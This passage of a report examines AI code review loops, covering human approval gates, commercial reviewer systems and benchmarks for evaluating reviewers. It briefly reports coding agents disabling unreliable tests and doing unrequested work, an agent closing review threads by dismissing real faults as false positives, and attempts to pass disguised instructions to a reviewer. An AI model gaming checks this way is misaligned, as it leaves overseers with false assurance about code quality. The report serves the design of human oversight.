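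Others require explicit permission at each milestone, as Abdo and Brom do and as Dhruv and colleagues did between the stages of their translation project. *SDAD* (2026) also puts a gate after each phase, but lets either an accountable person or an independent verification agent approve the work. The case for early gates is that a wrong requirement is easiest to fix before anyone has written code for it. In Abdo and Brom's projects, an AI reviewer reported a blocking problem in the first version of 15 of 20 documents, although nobody confirmed how many were real.

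These positions are partly compatible, since someone can approve a specification carefully and never read the diff. The main disagreement is over whether the evidence is good enough to replace reading the diff. Much of that evidence comes from other agents, and Manji warns that a person who checks an agent's findings may also overlook what the agent missed. By reading the code, the team also learns how its own software works, which it can't learn from test results. However, a rule that people must read everything doesn't ensure that they will, and approvals without comment can then make the review look more thorough than it was.

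A middle position is to sort changes by risk and by how easily the team can undo them. Macedo wants human approval for anything irreversible. Bindschaedler and colleagues give an example of a rule that lets documentation changes merge without human approval if they touch only listed files and pass the other checks. Changes to login code, cryptography, software dependencies or deployment scripts would never qualify. In *Research-Native by Construction*, the user authorises certain classes of risk in advance, but a person always handles high-risk confirmations.

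This seems the most sensible approach, but a bad sorting rule can let through changes that needed a person. In the translation data that Bindschaedler and colleagues examined, a single rule for skipping review caused the added disagreement with earlier human decisions. The rule should rely on facts that don't depend on the agent's description, such as which files changed, rather than on the agent's own risk assessment. It should also account for harm that reverting the merge can't undo. A developer can restore the old password code in minutes, but that won't reverse access an attacker has already gained.

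The password change affects how people get into their accounts, so it should always go to a person. That person should read the code that creates and cancels the reset link and try using the same link twice, but can probably leave the layout of the email to automated checks.

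## Automated code review loops in use

Several companies have described the review loops they run or sell in enough detail to compare them with the password loop. Each company supplied the figures for its own system, so they are not independent measurements.

### Cloudflare's specialist reviewers

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, has AI agents review its engineers' code. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), a review starts when an engineer opens a merge request, which is what the code-hosting service GitLab calls a pull request.

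Up to seven specialist agents read the change, covering security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules and the file of project instructions for coding agents. The security reviewer's prompt, for example, lists both what to report and what to ignore, such as theoretical risks that need unlikely conditions. Cloudflare found the list of what to ignore more valuable, because without it engineers get a flood of speculative warnings and learn to ignore them.

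A coordinator, which normally runs on a more capable model, then removes duplicates, drops doubtful findings and makes the decision. It approves a change that has only suggestions, or a few warnings with no risk to production. If several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, it withdraws any earlier approval. It blocks the merge if any finding is critical, meaning that it would cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit it. The target is a severity threshold, which Cloudflare deliberately set to favour approval.

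The number of reviewers depends on the change. A change of at most ten lines usually gets the coordinator and one general reviewer. Every specialist reviews a change if it is longer than 100 lines or touches security-related files, as the password change would.

The engineer gets one structured comment, with notes on specific lines. After the engineer pushes a fix, the coordinator receives its previous review and the status of each finding. It closes the findings that the engineer has fixed and repeats the ones that remain. If the engineer replies "won't fix", the coordinator treats the finding as resolved.

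Cloudflare limits how long each review can run but mentions no limit on the number of rounds. Most specialist reviewers have five minutes, the code quality reviewer has ten, and the whole group has 25. Cloudflare also doesn't describe a coding agent that automatically fixes the problems the reviewers find, so its system is a bounded judge inside a process that the engineer controls.

The coordinator also reads the author's description of the change and the comments on it. Cloudflare removes the markers that an author could use to disguise text as system instructions, but an ordinary claim, such as "this follows the security handbook", would still reach the coordinator.

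| Measure, 10 March to 9 April 2026 | Cloudflare's own figure |
|---|---|
| Reviews | 131,246 |
| Merge requests | 48,095, in 5,169 repositories |
| Reviews per merge request | 2.7 on average |
| Duration of a review | median 3 min 39 s; 99% within 10 min 21 s |
| Cost of a review | mean $1.19, median $0.98; 99% within $4.45 |
| Findings | 159,103, or about 1.2 per review |
| Forced approvals | 288, or 0.6% of merge requests |

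At the mean cost, Cloudflare's reviews came to about $3.25 per merge request and $156,000 for the month. Another company might pay more for the same setup, because Cloudflare runs one of its models, which read 11.7 billion tokens, on its own platform and counts it as free.

A human reviewer can force an approval by commenting "break glass", for instance to release an urgent fix. Cloudflare is proudest of how rarely this happened. The low figure suggests that the system seldom got in the way, but it doesn't show that engineers agreed with the findings, because the system leans towards approval and an engineer who disagrees can reply "won't fix" without forcing an approval. Cloudflare also doesn't report how many merge requests the system blocked, so the share of blocks that people overrode is unknown.

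The total number of findings may also include the same fault several times, because an unfixed finding appears again in every later review. Cloudflare's table is also inconsistent with its statement that the security reviewer had the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%. The table lists 6,460 critical findings among the code quality reviewer's 74,898, which is 8.6%.

Cloudflare claims "impressive accuracy" but gives no error rate or count of missed defects. It says the system doesn't replace human review, but doesn't say whether a person must approve every change. It acknowledges that the automated reviewers struggle with a system's overall design, effects on other systems and bugs that depend on timing. A reset link that works in two windows could easily be a timing bug, so even the full set of reviewers might miss it.

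### Spotify's tests and model judge

Spotify uses background agents to change thousands of software components without direct human supervision. The loop it described in December 2025 has a coding agent as the worker and two kinds of judge.

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* explains that deterministic programs called verifiers first check the formatting, build the code and run the tests. The harness chooses the verifiers from the files it finds in the project. The agent can request a check at any time, but it has no information about which verifiers run or how. If a check fails, the agent gets only the most relevant error messages, which saves space in its context.

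A model judge then compares the diff with the original prompt. Spotify added the judge because some agents did work nobody had asked for, such as reorganising code or disabling unreliable tests. The judge doesn't appear to receive the agent's account of the work.

The target is for every check to pass. The harness runs all the relevant verifiers again before the agent can open a pull request. If one fails, no pull request opens and the user sees an error message. Engineers review the pull requests that do open, but Spotify doesn't give its rules for approval and merging.

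Spotify reports that, over "thousands" of sessions, the judge rejects the agent's work in about a quarter of them, and the agent recovers in about half of those. So in roughly one session in eight, the agent's work never passes the judge.

The figures show that the judge has a large effect, but they don't measure whether its decisions are right. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so some refusals may have been mistakes. Some recoveries may also have happened because the judge changed its verdict, not because the agent made a real repair. The judge most often refused because the agent had gone beyond its instructions.

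Spotify worries most about pull requests that pass every test but do the wrong thing, because these are hard to spot across thousands of components. It doesn't report how many of them the judge catches or how many reach production. It also states no limit on attempts, time or cost, so it is unclear what ends a session when the agent keeps failing.

### Greptile's five-round loop

The product closest to the password loop is greploop, a command from Greptile, which sells an AI code reviewer. The command is a file of instructions for Claude Code, and Greptile's *Agent Skills* describes the cycle.

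| Element | greploop |
|---|---|
| Judge | Greptile's reviewer |
| Target | a score of 5 out of 5 and no unresolved comments |
| Feedback | the score and comments on specific lines |
| Attempt limit | five rounds |
| Stop conditions | the target is met, or the limit is reached |
| Release | outside the loop, which has no merge step |

When the loop reaches its limit, the agent reports the last score and lists the remaining issues, so the user can tell a run that hit the limit from one that succeeded. In Greptile's example, the agent stops after five rounds with a score of 4 out of 5 and two unresolved comments, about limiting requests and a missing database index.

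Greptile's *Anatomy of a Review* defines each score from 0 to 5. A 5 means the code is ready for production, a 4 means it needs minor polish, a 3 means the implementation has problems, a 2 means there are significant bugs, and a 0 or 1 means there are critical problems. The score depends on the number and severity of the issues, the complexity of the change and how well the code fits the project's existing patterns. Greptile warns that a 3 on a payments feature is more serious than a 3 on an internal script.

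These descriptions help, but they don't specify how many issues of each kind separate a 4 from a 5. Greptile advises merging a 4 after small fixes, so the loop's target is stricter than the vendor's own advice. The last rounds may make only minor changes, each of which could break something.

The agent can influence the second half of the target, zero unresolved comments. According to the copy of the instructions in Claude Code Marketplaces' *Greploop*, the agent decides whether each comment needs a code change. If it considers a comment a false positive, it notes this and closes the thread. Wrongly dismissing a real fault therefore also reduces the number of unresolved comments. The score is the better safeguard because Greptile controls it.

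The exit conditions don't include passing the project's tests either. A change could score 5 with a failing test, so the team needs a separate rule that blocks the merge until the tests pass. Greptile publishes another free command, check-pr, that looks at failing checks, but greploop doesn't require it.

The limit of five rounds is also set only in the prompt, so a cautious team could count the rounds in its own script and start the agent separately for each one.

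The worker and the judge may also be related models. Anthropic's *Greptile builds truly agentic code review with Claude Agent SDK* reports that Greptile's reviewer ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and greploop runs in Claude Code. Greptile may have changed its model since, so a buyer who wants unrelated models would need to ask which one it uses now.

Although greploop never merges, Greptile offers a separate approval feature in beta. Greptile's *Key features* says that it approves only pull requests with a clean 5 and a low risk rating. The team sets the highest risk it will accept and can exclude files or authors. If a team used both features, the same reviewer would guide the repairs and approve the result. Greptile recommends automatic approval only for low-risk changes, which would rule out the password change.

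Greptile's documentation doesn't report the figures a buyer would most need: how many runs reach a 5, how many rounds they take, and how often people later find defects in code that scored 5.

### Anthropic's advisory reviewer

Anthropic sells an automated reviewer, *Code Review*, that can neither approve nor block a change. Several agents look for different kinds of bug, and a further step checks each suspected bug against the code's behaviour. The system posts the remaining findings in order of severity.

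Anthropic's reviewer has no built-in target. Its result appears beside the project's tests as a neutral check, which GitHub never counts as a failure. A team that wants a target can write a script that reads the number of important findings and blocks the merge if there are any. The reviewer can run once, on request or after every push, and Anthropic states no limit on the number of rounds. An organisation can set a monthly spending cap.

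Anthropic suggests telling the reviewer to report only important findings after the first round, so that style comments don't send a one-line fix into a seventh round.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports results from using the system on nearly all of the company's pull requests. The share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer found issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50 lines, averaging 0.5. It once caught a one-line change that would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer said they would not have noticed the problem.

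Anthropic adds that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. This probably isn't a false alarm rate, because an engineer can ignore a finding without marking it, and Anthropic doesn't say how many findings were assessed. The rise to 54% measures how much the reviewer comments, and Anthropic gives no matching figure for defects that reached users.

An Anthropic review takes 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. That is roughly 13 to 21 times Cloudflare's mean cost, but the two companies reviewed different code, and neither published an error rate that would show whether the more expensive reviews are more accurate. A loop repeats this cost every round, so five rounds at Anthropic's average would cost $75 to $125, not counting the coding agent's work.

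### Merging with and without a person

Stripe, a payments company, keeps people in charge of release and gives its coding agents very few attempts. Stripe's *Minions* describes agents that run in isolated environments, with tests as the judge. A local check takes less than five seconds. The server then runs a selection from more than three million tests and applies any available automatic fixes.

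If a test still fails, the agent gets the failure and may push one more version. The run then ends, because Stripe found that further rounds brought diminishing returns. An engineer checks the result and asks another engineer to review it, so the person who requested the work isn't its only reviewer. Stripe first reported more than 1,000 merged pull requests a week from these agents and later raised the figure to 1,300. Stripe doesn't say how many runs fail after the second round.

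OpenAI has tried a much looser arrangement. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product for which Codex agents wrote all the code. An agent reviews its own change, requests reviews from other agents and repeats this until all the agent reviewers are satisfied. Lopopolo mentions no limit on rounds. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and agents often merge their own work.

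The team merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months as it grew from three engineers to seven. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce so much code, corrections take little effort and waiting holds up a lot of work. He also says the approach would be irresponsible in a slower project and shouldn't be expected to work elsewhere without similar investment.

The figures measure output but not quality, and Lopopolo doesn't report how many faults users found. Engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor agent-written code until the team gave much of that work to other agents. Mistakes are also less serious in a product with hundreds of internal users than in a payment system.

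Other companies let agents approve some changes and send the rest to people. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes such a system at Vercel, a web hosting company. The repository receives more than 400 pull requests a week, all of which used to need human approval. An agent now reviews and merges 58% of them without a human reviewer, and the average time to merge has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9.

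At first, Vercel's agent only classified each change by risk, and the team spent about three weeks comparing its ratings with their own and revising the prompt. Engineers could then see the ratings and mark them as wrong. The agent started approving low-risk changes only after that, and high-risk changes still need a person's approval. This order is sensible because the team could find bad classifications before they caused a merge.

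Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that the company automatically approves more than 19% of pull requests in its two main codebases. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a similar division by risk, with deterministic checks as well as a model reviewer. It claims that automatic review reduces the median time to close a change by over 330%, which can't be literally true because a time can't fall by more than 100%. It may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long, but some of that difference would come from sending the harder changes to people.

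### Closed comments and real repairs

Some operators publish the share of comments that developers resolved. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites an estimate of nearly 40% for AutoCommenter, a Google tool that checks code against the company's written best practices. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites 73.8% for automated comments at Beko, a household appliance maker.

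These figures don't show that Beko's reviewer is almost twice as good, because the two tools look for different things and a developer can close a comment without fixing anything. A third figure, 7.5% at Google, isn't comparable with either because it measures the share of all reviewer comments that code authors addressed by applying an edit suggested by a model.

*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* distinguishes between applying an edit, closing a thread and confirming that the fault is gone. This distinction is especially important when an agent closes the threads. A successful greploop run always ends with no unresolved comments, whether the agent repaired the faults or dismissed them, so one can tell very little about the code from its resolution rate.

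### When the reviewer fails or times out

An automated reviewer that must approve code before release will sometimes be unavailable. The operator then has to choose between letting unreviewed code through and stopping everyone's work.

| System | Can the reviewer block a merge? | Must a person release the work? | What happens if the reviewer fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | yes, but a person can override it | not stated | an older model may take over; the effect of a complete failure is not stated |
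| Spotify | a failed check prevents a pull request from opening | engineers review, but the merge rule is not stated | not stated for the model judge |
| Greptile's greploop | no, it only keeps the loop running | the loop leaves the merge to others | someone must request another review |
| Anthropic | only if the team adds its own rule | approval is left to people | the merge can go ahead |
| Lopopolo's team at OpenAI | agents continue until reviewers are satisfied | no | not stated |

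Anthropic designed its code review not to block anyone's work, so a review that fails or times out still ends with a neutral check, and the check's title names the problem. Some interrupted reviews restart automatically, but otherwise a person has to request a new one. When the organisation reaches its spending cap, the system skips the review and leaves a comment. This is reasonable for an advisory reviewer, but a team that blocks merges based on the number of important findings has to make sure its script treats a missing number as an error, not as zero.

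Cloudflare puts more effort into keeping the reviewer running. It stops a specialist that produces no output for 60 seconds. If a model is overloaded, the system switches to an older one from the same family and tests the original again after two minutes. Staff can also turn off a model provider, and running jobs switch away from it within five seconds. The system doesn't switch models for problems another model wouldn't solve, such as bad login credentials or a change too large to read.

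The substitution lets engineers keep working, but two reviews of the same merge request may come from different judges. In a loop that compares scores between attempts, this would break the rule that scoring stays fixed. It matters less at Cloudflare, where each review leads to a new decision, although the older model may still be more lenient.

A partial failure is harder to notice. If the security specialist times out and the others find nothing, the coordinator might approve a change that no security reviewer finished reading. Cloudflare doesn't explain how the coordinator handles this. For a change to login code, the harness should withhold approval until every required specialist has finished its review.

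On GitHub, the published instructions for Greptile's loop tell the agent to wait until the review check appears and finishes, with no time limit. If the check never appears, the attempt never ends and the limit of five rounds has no effect. If the check finishes with an error, the instructions still tell the agent to read the most recently updated score. That score could belong to an earlier version of the code, so the loop should confirm which commit the reviewer scored.

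Slow reviews cause trouble even when they eventually finish. Cloudflare's engineers often cancelled jobs because a model that was still working looked frozen. A message every 30 seconds almost eliminated the problem. Codacy's *Agentic SDLC Loop Engineering* describes a team at the technology company Black Box that ran the reviewer CodeRabbit before uploading code, but dropped it because it kept timing out. Codacy sells the product the team preferred, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two tools, but it does show that a team may stop using a check that is too slow.

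If a review in the password loop fails or times out and a retry doesn't help, the run should end as an error. A person could still merge an urgent repair through an override like Cloudflare's, which works even during a model provider's outage because the system checks for it before the review starts. The record should then show that a person released the change without a completed review.

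## How code review loops are evaluated

An evaluation can cover the reviewer's findings, the code the loop produces, or the whole loop, including its cost and the human time it takes. A good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

Counting a reviewer's correct findings can give credit to a review that leads to an inadequate repair. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request that added a database field with a 200-character limit. The human reviewer asked for a text field without that limit. Claude Code noticed the same problem but suggested raising the limit to 400 characters or adding a note to the documentation. When a coding agent revised the code using Claude Code's comment, the result failed a test that checked for the unlimited field.

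A method can also produce good code even when its review comments score badly. With its original prompts, Qiu and Gill's Adversarial Review method ranked first on programming tasks but last on review comments.

In the argument about replacing human reviewers, *The End of Code Review* (2026) calls SWE-bench the most direct evidence of what agents can do. But SWE-bench tests whether an agent can write a patch for a problem it has been given, while a reviewer has to find problems in a patch without being told what they are. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, argues that scores on the first task don't predict ability at the second. The results of Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SWR-Bench*, also suggest this, because their ranking of models did not consistently match the SWE-bench rankings. For example, GPT-4o did slightly better as a reviewer than the newer Claude 4 Opus.

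A loop can improve the code without being worthwhile. If it fixes two more changes in every hundred but engineers spend an hour a day dismissing its false alarms, the team may be worse off.

### Precision, recall and comments acted on

Suppose the first version of the password change has five real faults. The AI reviewer makes four comments. Three describe real faults, and the fourth wrongly claims that the code never checks the email address.

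| Fault | Severity | Weight | Did the reviewer find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link works twice in a row | critical | 4 | no |
| The link works in two windows | critical | 4 | no |
| The link never expires | high | 2 | yes |
| A user can request unlimited emails | medium | 1 | yes |
| An error message is unclear | low | 0.5 | yes |

Precision is the share of comments that are right, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Recall is the share of faults that the reviewer found, here 3 of 5, or 60%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which is 67% in this case. More generally, with P for precision and R for recall,

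F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

A β above 1 gives recall more influence, and a β below 1 gives precision more.

All three numbers look decent, although the reviewer missed both critical faults. The weights in the table come from *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), which counts a critical finding eight times as much as a low one. With these weights, the reviewer's findings earn 3.5 of 11.5 points, so its recall falls to 30%. The coding agent never receives a report of the two critical faults, so the run could end as done with both still in the code.

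A third measure is the share of comments the developer acts on. If the developer fixes the expiry and the error message but postpones the email limit, the share is 2 of 4, or 50%. This measure is easy to collect, but it counts the correct comment about emails the same as the false one about the address.

Evaluators can measure precision just by checking the review comments, but measuring recall requires a complete list of the problems in the code, which nobody has for a real pull request.

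### Six benchmarks and their answer keys

Benchmarks therefore need a substitute, called an answer key, for the complete list. Most builders start from what human reviewers wrote. Kumar collected the human comments from the original reviews of 350 pull requests, leaving out pull requests where more than 30% of the comments seemed to come from AI tools. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses 601 review tasks from 70 Python projects. It scores each review partly on whether it points to the right place and resembles the human comment, and partly with model judges.

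Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two review comments identify the same problem. In another example from Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, a person and Codex reported the same crash on malformed input, but their comments scored 0 out of 100 on a standard measure of shared phrases. Zeng and colleagues avoided this by having a model extract each change that reviewers had requested and having people check the results. A second model then decided whether a new review identified the same problem. In half of their 1,000 pull requests, the reviewers had requested no changes, so a tool that comments on everything scores badly.

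Zhang, Ruan and colleagues turned human comments into tests. In their benchmark, c-CRAB, a tool reviews a change, a coding agent revises the code using the review, and the tests run on the revision. This comes closest to a bounded loop, though it allows only one round of feedback and the reviewer never sees the revision.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used known bugs instead of comments as the answer key. They took bugs from SWE-bench, found the lines that each repair changed, and traced those lines back to an earlier pull request. A reviewer succeeds if it catches the bug in that pull request. The people who merged the pull request had let the bug through, so the key does not depend on what they noticed. The tracing can go wrong, because the last pull request to change a line didn't necessarily cause the bug.

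Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, counted a suggestion as useful if the developer then made a matching change. They also tested the tools on 50 pull requests for which experts had listed 136 faults.

| Benchmark | Builder | Size | Answer key | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWR-Bench, by Zeng and colleagues | Peking University and others | 1,000 pull requests | changes that reviewers requested | F1 of 20.9% in one pass, 23.8% when a model merges five reviews |
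| CodeFuse-CR-Bench, by Guo and colleagues | Ant Group and two universities | 601 tasks | human comments | Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall |
| SWE-PRBench, by Kumar | an independent researcher | 350 pull requests | human comments | 31% of the issues people raised |
| c-CRAB, by Zhang, Ruan and colleagues | National University of Singapore and others | 184 pull requests, 234 tests | tests made from human comments | 32.1% of tests passed |
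| CR-Bench-v2, by Pereira and colleagues | Nutanix, a software company | 584 bugs, 174 of them in the verified set | bugs that people later reported | about 34% of the verified set |
| CodeReviewBench, by Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues | Martian, an AI company, with authors from Greptile and Augment | over 500,000 pull requests | what developers changed after the review | F1 of 57.6% |

The percentages measure different things, so the 57.6% in the last row doesn't mean that its leading tool is better than the others. The benchmarks also overlap. SWR-Bench uses the same 12 Python projects as SWE-bench, CR-Bench-v2 reuses SWE-bench's bugs, and c-CRAB builds on the dataset behind CodeFuse-CR-Bench, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than six independent results, especially for languages other than Python. The newest ranking of commercial tools covers March and April 2026, and current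 versions may well do better.

The results on known bugs are probably the most relevant to a loop that stops when the reviewer has no more objections. Pereira and colleagues found that their two best systems, based on GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, caught nearly half of the high-severity bugs and about a quarter of the medium-severity ones. Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78.0% of the time but caught only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team that judged it by the quality of its comments could easily overlook how much it missed. Pereira and colleagues conclude that such agents should assist human reviewers, not decide on merges.

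An automated code reviewer's score depends on which model grades it. Three models graded the same comments, and one of them gave the highest usefulness score to all nine systems. A comparison of two reviewers is therefore fair only if the same model grades both.

### Why past comments are an incomplete answer key

A human reviewer comments on only some of the problems in a change. If the AI reviewer in the password loop reports that a user can request unlimited emails, and the human reviewer missed that problem, most of these benchmarks either ignore the finding or count it as a false alarm.

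This seems to happen often. On six pull requests from c-CRAB, two annotators judged 77 of 92 AI comments (84%) useful, although the four tools had passed only 20% to 32% of the tests. In SWR-Bench, no model's findings matched the reviewers' requests more than 17% of the time. These results are compatible because a comment may be valid without being something the original reviewers wanted. The share of comments worth a developer's time probably lies between the two figures. The annotators counted any suggestion that improved the code as useful, and developers ignore many of those.

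Zhang, Ruan and colleagues report a human score of 100% on c-CRAB and describe a clear gap between people and the tools. But the tests come from the same human comments that received this score, and the researchers discarded every comment that their coding agent couldn't use to pass the test. Only 234 of 1,313 comments remained after the whole selection. A second human reviewer would probably raise different points and score well below 100%.

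The benchmark also doesn't penalize extra comments. Claude Code passed the most tests but made 1,336 comments, while Codex passed 20.1% with 324. The two tools tied on the 42 tests that ran the code. Claude Code's lead over Codex came entirely from tests that checked the source text for a particular change, and some of those tests accept only one way of making a repair.

An answer key written by experts can still be incomplete and contain errors. Several teams have worked through the same 50 pull requests that Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues used, and each found real faults that earlier teams had missed. In 41 cases, at least three unrelated tools raised a concern that was not in the key. Many of these were real bugs, including a web page that let attackers insert their own scripts. The key also had entries that probably didn't belong there. No tool found six of its faults, four of which were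 minor matters of style, and at least three other entries were wrong or debatable.

When the answer key omits real faults, a tool's measured precision is too low, because correct comments about those faults count as errors. Its measured recall tends to be too high, because the tool is scored against fewer faults.

### What developers do with the comments

The developer-behaviour data doesn't require an answer key and covers far more code than anyone could label by hand. Its main weakness is that developers often show no visible response to a review. Of 518,000 merged pull requests that an AI tool had reviewed, 60.8% had no later commits, and in 83.8% nobody other than the author commented after the tool did. When there is no response, the review may have been useless or unread, or the code may have been fine. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues excluded pull requests with no human activity after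 the review, along with some others, and kept about 41% of the data.

One evaluation defines recall unusually, as the share of the developer's later repairs that match a suggestion from the tool. This leaves out bugs that both the tool and the developer missed, so the tool scores 100% if the developer repairs only what it mentioned.

The precision figures are more trustworthy. Experts who didn't know what the developers had done judged 91 of 150 comments to be real issues, and the tools they rated as more accurate also tended to score higher on developer behaviour. The precision ranking agreed fairly well with the ranking on the 50 expert-labelled pull requests, with a correlation of 0.69 across 11 tools and a wide interval of 0.12 to 0.94, while the F1 rankings showed no agreement.

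Even within one dataset, the ranking depends on the relative weight of precision and recall. CodeRabbit rose from eighth of 11 to first when the formula favored recall instead of precision, while Greptile fell from second to seventh. The more precise tool might suit a loop with strong tests and a careful human reader, but a loop that relies mainly on the tool to catch defects needs recall. The authors include employees of Greptile and Augment, whose products appear in the ranking, but they published their code and prompts so others can check them.

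The size of a change affected the scores more than its programming language or subject did. Recall fell from 59.9% for changes of up to 50 lines to 26.0% for changes of 1,000 lines or more. An average over all pull requests would therefore overstate recall for a team whose agents usually write large changes.

Developer behaviour is much less informative inside a bounded loop, because the coding agent is instructed to act on comments. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues exclude pull requests opened by bot accounts, but an agent that works through a person's account, as Manji's did, would still count as a developer.

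### Hidden tests and maintainers' judgement

Evaluators usually run the final code against tests that the agent has not seen. *UTBoost* (2025) says that SWE-bench uses two groups of tests for each problem. Tests in the first group fail before the repair and should pass afterwards. Those in the second already pass and should still pass after the repair, which checks that it didn't break something else.

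These tests can be wrong. Human annotators had approved all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI audited 138 that models often failed to solve. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the audit found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The rate among the other 362 is unknown, because OpenAI chose the 138 for their difficulty. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, found about 30% of the tasks broken.

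Some models had also been trained on the answers. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues note that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after finding that leading models could reproduce the official fixes word for word.

Both problems can distort a comparison between an agent with a review loop and the same agent without one. If the agent remembers the official repair, it will pass with or without review. If a test accepts only one of several correct repairs, a reviewer that steers the agent towards a different correct one lowers the score without making the code worse. A small gain or loss on such a benchmark is therefore hard to interpret, even when both versions are run on the same tests.

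Maintainers, who are responsible for a project's code, also consider things that hidden tests rarely cover. In the raw data behind SWR-Bench, fewer than 15% of the changes that reviewers requested affected what the software does, and most concerned documentation, style or structure. Similarly, 192 of the 234 tests in the c-CRAB data check how the code is written, and only 42 run it. A patch can therefore pass every hidden test and still need several changes before a maintainer merges it.

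A maintainer's verdict is also an imperfect measure of quality. A maintainer may reject sound code over a matter of taste, or approve a password link that works in two windows because the code is tidy. Developers also disagree with each other. When three of them labelled 60 comments for Pereira and colleagues, agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. Because tests are better at detecting specific failures and maintainers are better at deciding whether they want to keep the code, an evaluation should report both results, along with the number of changes that pass one and fail the other.

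### Cost, rounds, later defects and human time

A team deciding whether to use a loop needs four more measures.

Cost per accepted change is the cost of all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of changes that people accept. It should include the reviewer model, the servers that run the tests and the time people spend. The invented figures below show how much human time can matter if a person reads every result and their time costs $1.50 a minute.

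| For 100 tasks | One attempt, no reviewer | Review loop |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost | $200 | $600 |
| Human review time | 2,000 minutes | 1,500 minutes |
| Accepted changes | 60 | 72 |
| Model cost per accepted change | $3.33 | $8.33 |
| Total cost per accepted change | $53.33 | $39.58 |

The loop is the cheaper option when human time is included, although it looks more expensive on model cost alone. It would remain cheaper until people spent more than 2,160 minutes on its results. If they had to spend 2,500 minutes because they were also sorting through the AI reviewer's comments, the cost would rise to $60.42 and the loop would become the more expensive option.

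Spending more on models doesn't reliably help a review system find more faults. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues built a simple review system and ran it with three combinations of models on the 50 expert-labelled pull requests. The runs cost $87, $408 and $491, and each found 48 of the listed faults, though not the same 48.

Rounds to completion is the number of attempts a run needs to meet its target. Runs that hit the attempt limit should be reported separately. If half the runs finish in two rounds and the other half stop at five without success, an average of 3.5 doesn't show that half the runs failed, and an average over only the successful runs makes the loop look quick and dependable.

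Evaluators should report the number of defects found per accepted change within a fixed period after its release, such as 90 days. Otherwise, older changes will look worse because people have had longer to find their faults.

Reviewer minutes are the time spent working on the change, including reading and dismissing AI comments. The time between opening and merging a pull request is a poor substitute, because most of it may be waiting. Public GitHub records don't help much either, since a developer who studies a review for twenty minutes and changes nothing leaves the same trace as one who never opened it.

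None of the six benchmarks measures reviewer time or defects after release. Macedo leaves a study with a measured budget to future work. Operators' figures usually cover cost per review or merge speed, and Dhruv and colleagues measured costs, but not per accepted change. He and colleagues' field data can't isolate the effect of AI review because AI coding expanded at the same time.

Statistical adjustment only partly solves this problem. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues adjusted their comparison for nine differences between pull requests, including size, language and the number of human reviewers. The adjustment moved GitHub Copilot from slightly worse than the other tools to slightly better, because people often used it in projects with only one developer. Teams also differ in ways that nobody recorded, so it is much safer to compare results on the same tasks with and without the loop.

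### A practical evaluation

A team could run such a comparison on its own code. It would start with about 100 real tasks from recent work, each with a fixed starting version and hidden tests that someone has checked by hand. Private tasks are best, because the model is less likely to have seen the answers. The same coding agent then does every task in three ways:

- one attempt with no reviewer
- repeated attempts with feedback from the tests only
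- repeated attempts with feedback from the tests and the AI reviewer

The last two versions should have the same spending limit. Without the tests-only version, the team couldn't tell whether an improvement came from the reviewer or from more attempts.

Even 100 tasks may be too few to show whether the full loop is better than the tests-only version. Suppose the full loop succeeds on 14 tasks where the tests-only version fails, and fails on 6 where the tests-only version succeeds. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 12% of the time. The team should decide in advance how large an improvement would justify the cost, and add tasks or repeat runs if the result is too uncertain.

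#### Seeded defects

Testing the reviewer separately requires changes with known faults. Someone other than the loop's author should write these changes without seeing the reviewer's prompt, and should include new kinds of defect, which the repaired judges in *Bounded Loops* failed on. Old bugs from the team's own records are another good source. The team can use the method of Pereira and colleagues to find the pull request that introduced each one.

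About half of the changes should be free of defects, as in SWR-Bench, so that the test also measures false alarms. Sixty defects are enough for a rough estimate of the reviewer's recall. If it finds 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 46%.

An evaluation should run the reviewer on each pull request several times, because a single run could make it look better or worse than it is. Zeng and colleagues ran one model five times on the same pull requests, and only 27 of the requested changes appeared in all five runs.

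#### Attempt limits

To compare attempt limits, the team can set a high one, such as eight, and save the code and verdict after each attempt. The saved results then show what would have happened under any lower limit, as in Yang and colleagues' replay of stopping rules. This works only if the limit is hidden from the agent, which might otherwise take more risks on its last attempt.

For each limit, the team should report how many runs ended with sound work accepted, defective work accepted or nothing accepted, and what the runs cost. The hidden tests and seeded defects give a first estimate of which accepted work is defective, and human assessors can correct that estimate.

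#### Blind human assessment

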